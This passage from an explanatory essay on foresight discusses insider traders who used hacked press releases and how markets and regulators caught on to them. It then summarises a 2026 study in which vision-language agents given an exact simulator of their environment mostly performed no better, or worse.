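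This doesn't mean they were poor traders. Some of the shares that moved most may have been hard to buy or sell in large amounts, although Xie allows for that in her 31% figure. The traders may also have avoided some of the best opportunities because a large bet just before a large price move attracts attention. The records come from legal cases, so they may overrepresent the trades that were easiest to prove.

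The people who write such announcements don't find prices easy to predict either. When Levine worked as a banker and a lawyer, he used to ask executives and bankers who had read a company's draft results whether its shares would rise or fall, and they always told him it could go either way.

A 77% success rate still made the traders rich because they could bet repeatedly. One group took more than 1,400 positions in about three years and made over $31 million, or roughly $22,000 per position. The students in the newspaper game had only 30 possible bets, and their news was about the whole economy rather than particular companies. The traders could also ignore nine announcements out of ten and wait for a clear one, and foresight that is hard to interpret is worth much more to an agent that can choose when to act on it.

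### How the market caught up

The traders' foresight lost value as they used it, because each purchase pushed up the share price and left less profit for the next buyer. The hackers also sold the same news to many people.

The hackers kept losing and regaining access to the newswires, so Akey and colleagues could compare announcements the hackers could read with similar ones they couldn't. About 44,000 announcements came out during the period. When the hackers had access, share prices reacted about 15% less to a given surprise after publication, because they had already moved on part of the news that afternoon. For the announcements named in the SEC's cases, the figure was as high as 50%. The 15% average includes many announcements that nobody traded on, so the higher figure is a better guide to what happened when the traders acted.

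An early draft of the study, *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2019), found signs that professional traders had noticed the unusual activity and traded in the same direction. They could infer from the trades which way prices were likely to go, without reading the stolen announcements. Their trades would have moved prices further before publication, leaving less profit for anyone who had the stolen news but hadn't yet traded.

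Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares at any time, protected themselves too. They profit from the gap between their buying and selling prices, but lose money to anyone who knows where the price is going. Akey and colleagues found that this gap widened when the hackers had access, but only in the afternoon, when the hackers usually had the news. The wider gap raised costs for everyone who traded those shares, including people with no inside knowledge.

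The traders couldn't hide their purchases by spreading them over several weeks, because their information lost its value once it was published. In many cases they had a few hours at most. Investigators eventually identified them from their trades. The SEC developed programs to look for price movements caused by trades just before announcements, and then traced who had made those trades. Ruth's actions in the game of Chicken revealed her foresight in the same way.

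### AI agents that could try a move first

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave AI agents foresight of consequences, which neither the students nor the traders had. They tested nine vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, on four kinds of task:

- FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into a hole;
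- Navigation, in which it finds its way to a target using a first-person view;
- PrimitiveSkill, in which it controls a robot arm that moves objects;
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto marked squares.

The agent could try an action in a copy of its environment, see the true result, and then decide what to do in the real one. Qian and colleagues compared three modes. In the first, the agent wasn't told about the copy; in the second, it could use the copy at any time; and in the third, it had to try each action in the copy before carrying it out. The table compares the first two modes.

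| Model | Tasks completed without the copy | Tasks completed with optional use | Share of tasks in which it used the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
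| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Free and accurate foresight made six of the nine models worse, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, and their average gain was so small that it may have been due to chance. Forcing the agents to use foresight lowered average performance on all four tasks, and by more than letting them choose did.

GPT-5 did improve in two of the tasks. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but fell from 74% to 71% in Navigation. If each model played 64 games of FrozenLake, as the usage figures imply, GPT-5 used the copy in 13 of them and won about eight more than it had without the copy. Some of that gain could be luck, but a simple trial should help most in FrozenLake, because an agent that sees a move end in a hole only has to choose another. In Sokoban, a bad push can look harmless and make the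 puzzle impossible to solve many moves later.

The agents used the free information poorly, so these results don't contradict Good's theorem. Qian and colleagues report that agents often kept simulating and replanning without getting any closer to the goal. Others misread what the copy showed them or lost track of the task. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the failures into types, so the exact proportions may be unreliable.

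Using the copy may also have left the agents with fewer steps for real actions. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues set out, trying an action in the copy counts towards the same step limit as a real action, so an agent that tries every action in the copy first could run out of steps before it finishes. This may explain part of the drop when the agents had to use the copy every time, and it is the same problem as a planner who checks plans until the deadline passes.

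Agents that used the copy more often in a task were less likely to complete it. This doesn't prove that the extra trials did harm, since an agent that is already stuck has more reason to try things out. But it suggests that the trials seldom got a struggling agent unstuck.

A related test shows that ignoring a forecast can be reasonable. Qian and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about pictures, many of which involved imagining how a scene would look from elsewhere or after a change. The models could use a video generator to show the imagined scene. Five of the nine did so in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Their scores hardly changed when they had this option. Unlike the exact copy in the other tasks, the video generator sometimes produced flawed pictures, so GPT-5 may have been right not to use it.

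Qian and colleagues trace the failures to how agents decided what to simulate, how to interpret the result, and when to act on it. An agent tended to think of one answer and use the simulation to confirm it. If that answer was wrong, a vague request could still produce a picture that seemed to support it. The researchers recommend that an agent propose several possibilities, simulate each one, and compare the results, which is close to choosing the best of *n* plans.

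The solitaire programs that improved so much with rollouts didn't have to make any of these three decisions, because their designers had decided in advance how to use the simulations. The vision-language models had to work out how to use them during the task.

To make agents better at these decisions, Qian and colleagues suggest dividing the work among three parts of the agent. One would decide whether to simulate or act, another would compare the results with the agent's expectations, and the third would track the goal. They also suggest training agents by rewarding useful simulations. To avoid teaching an agent to simulate everything, they would penalise repeated requests and reward those that reduce its uncertainty. The nine models they tested didn't include Claude or Gemini, and much stronger agents have appeared since, so newer systems may already make better use of an exact copy than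 GPT-5 did.
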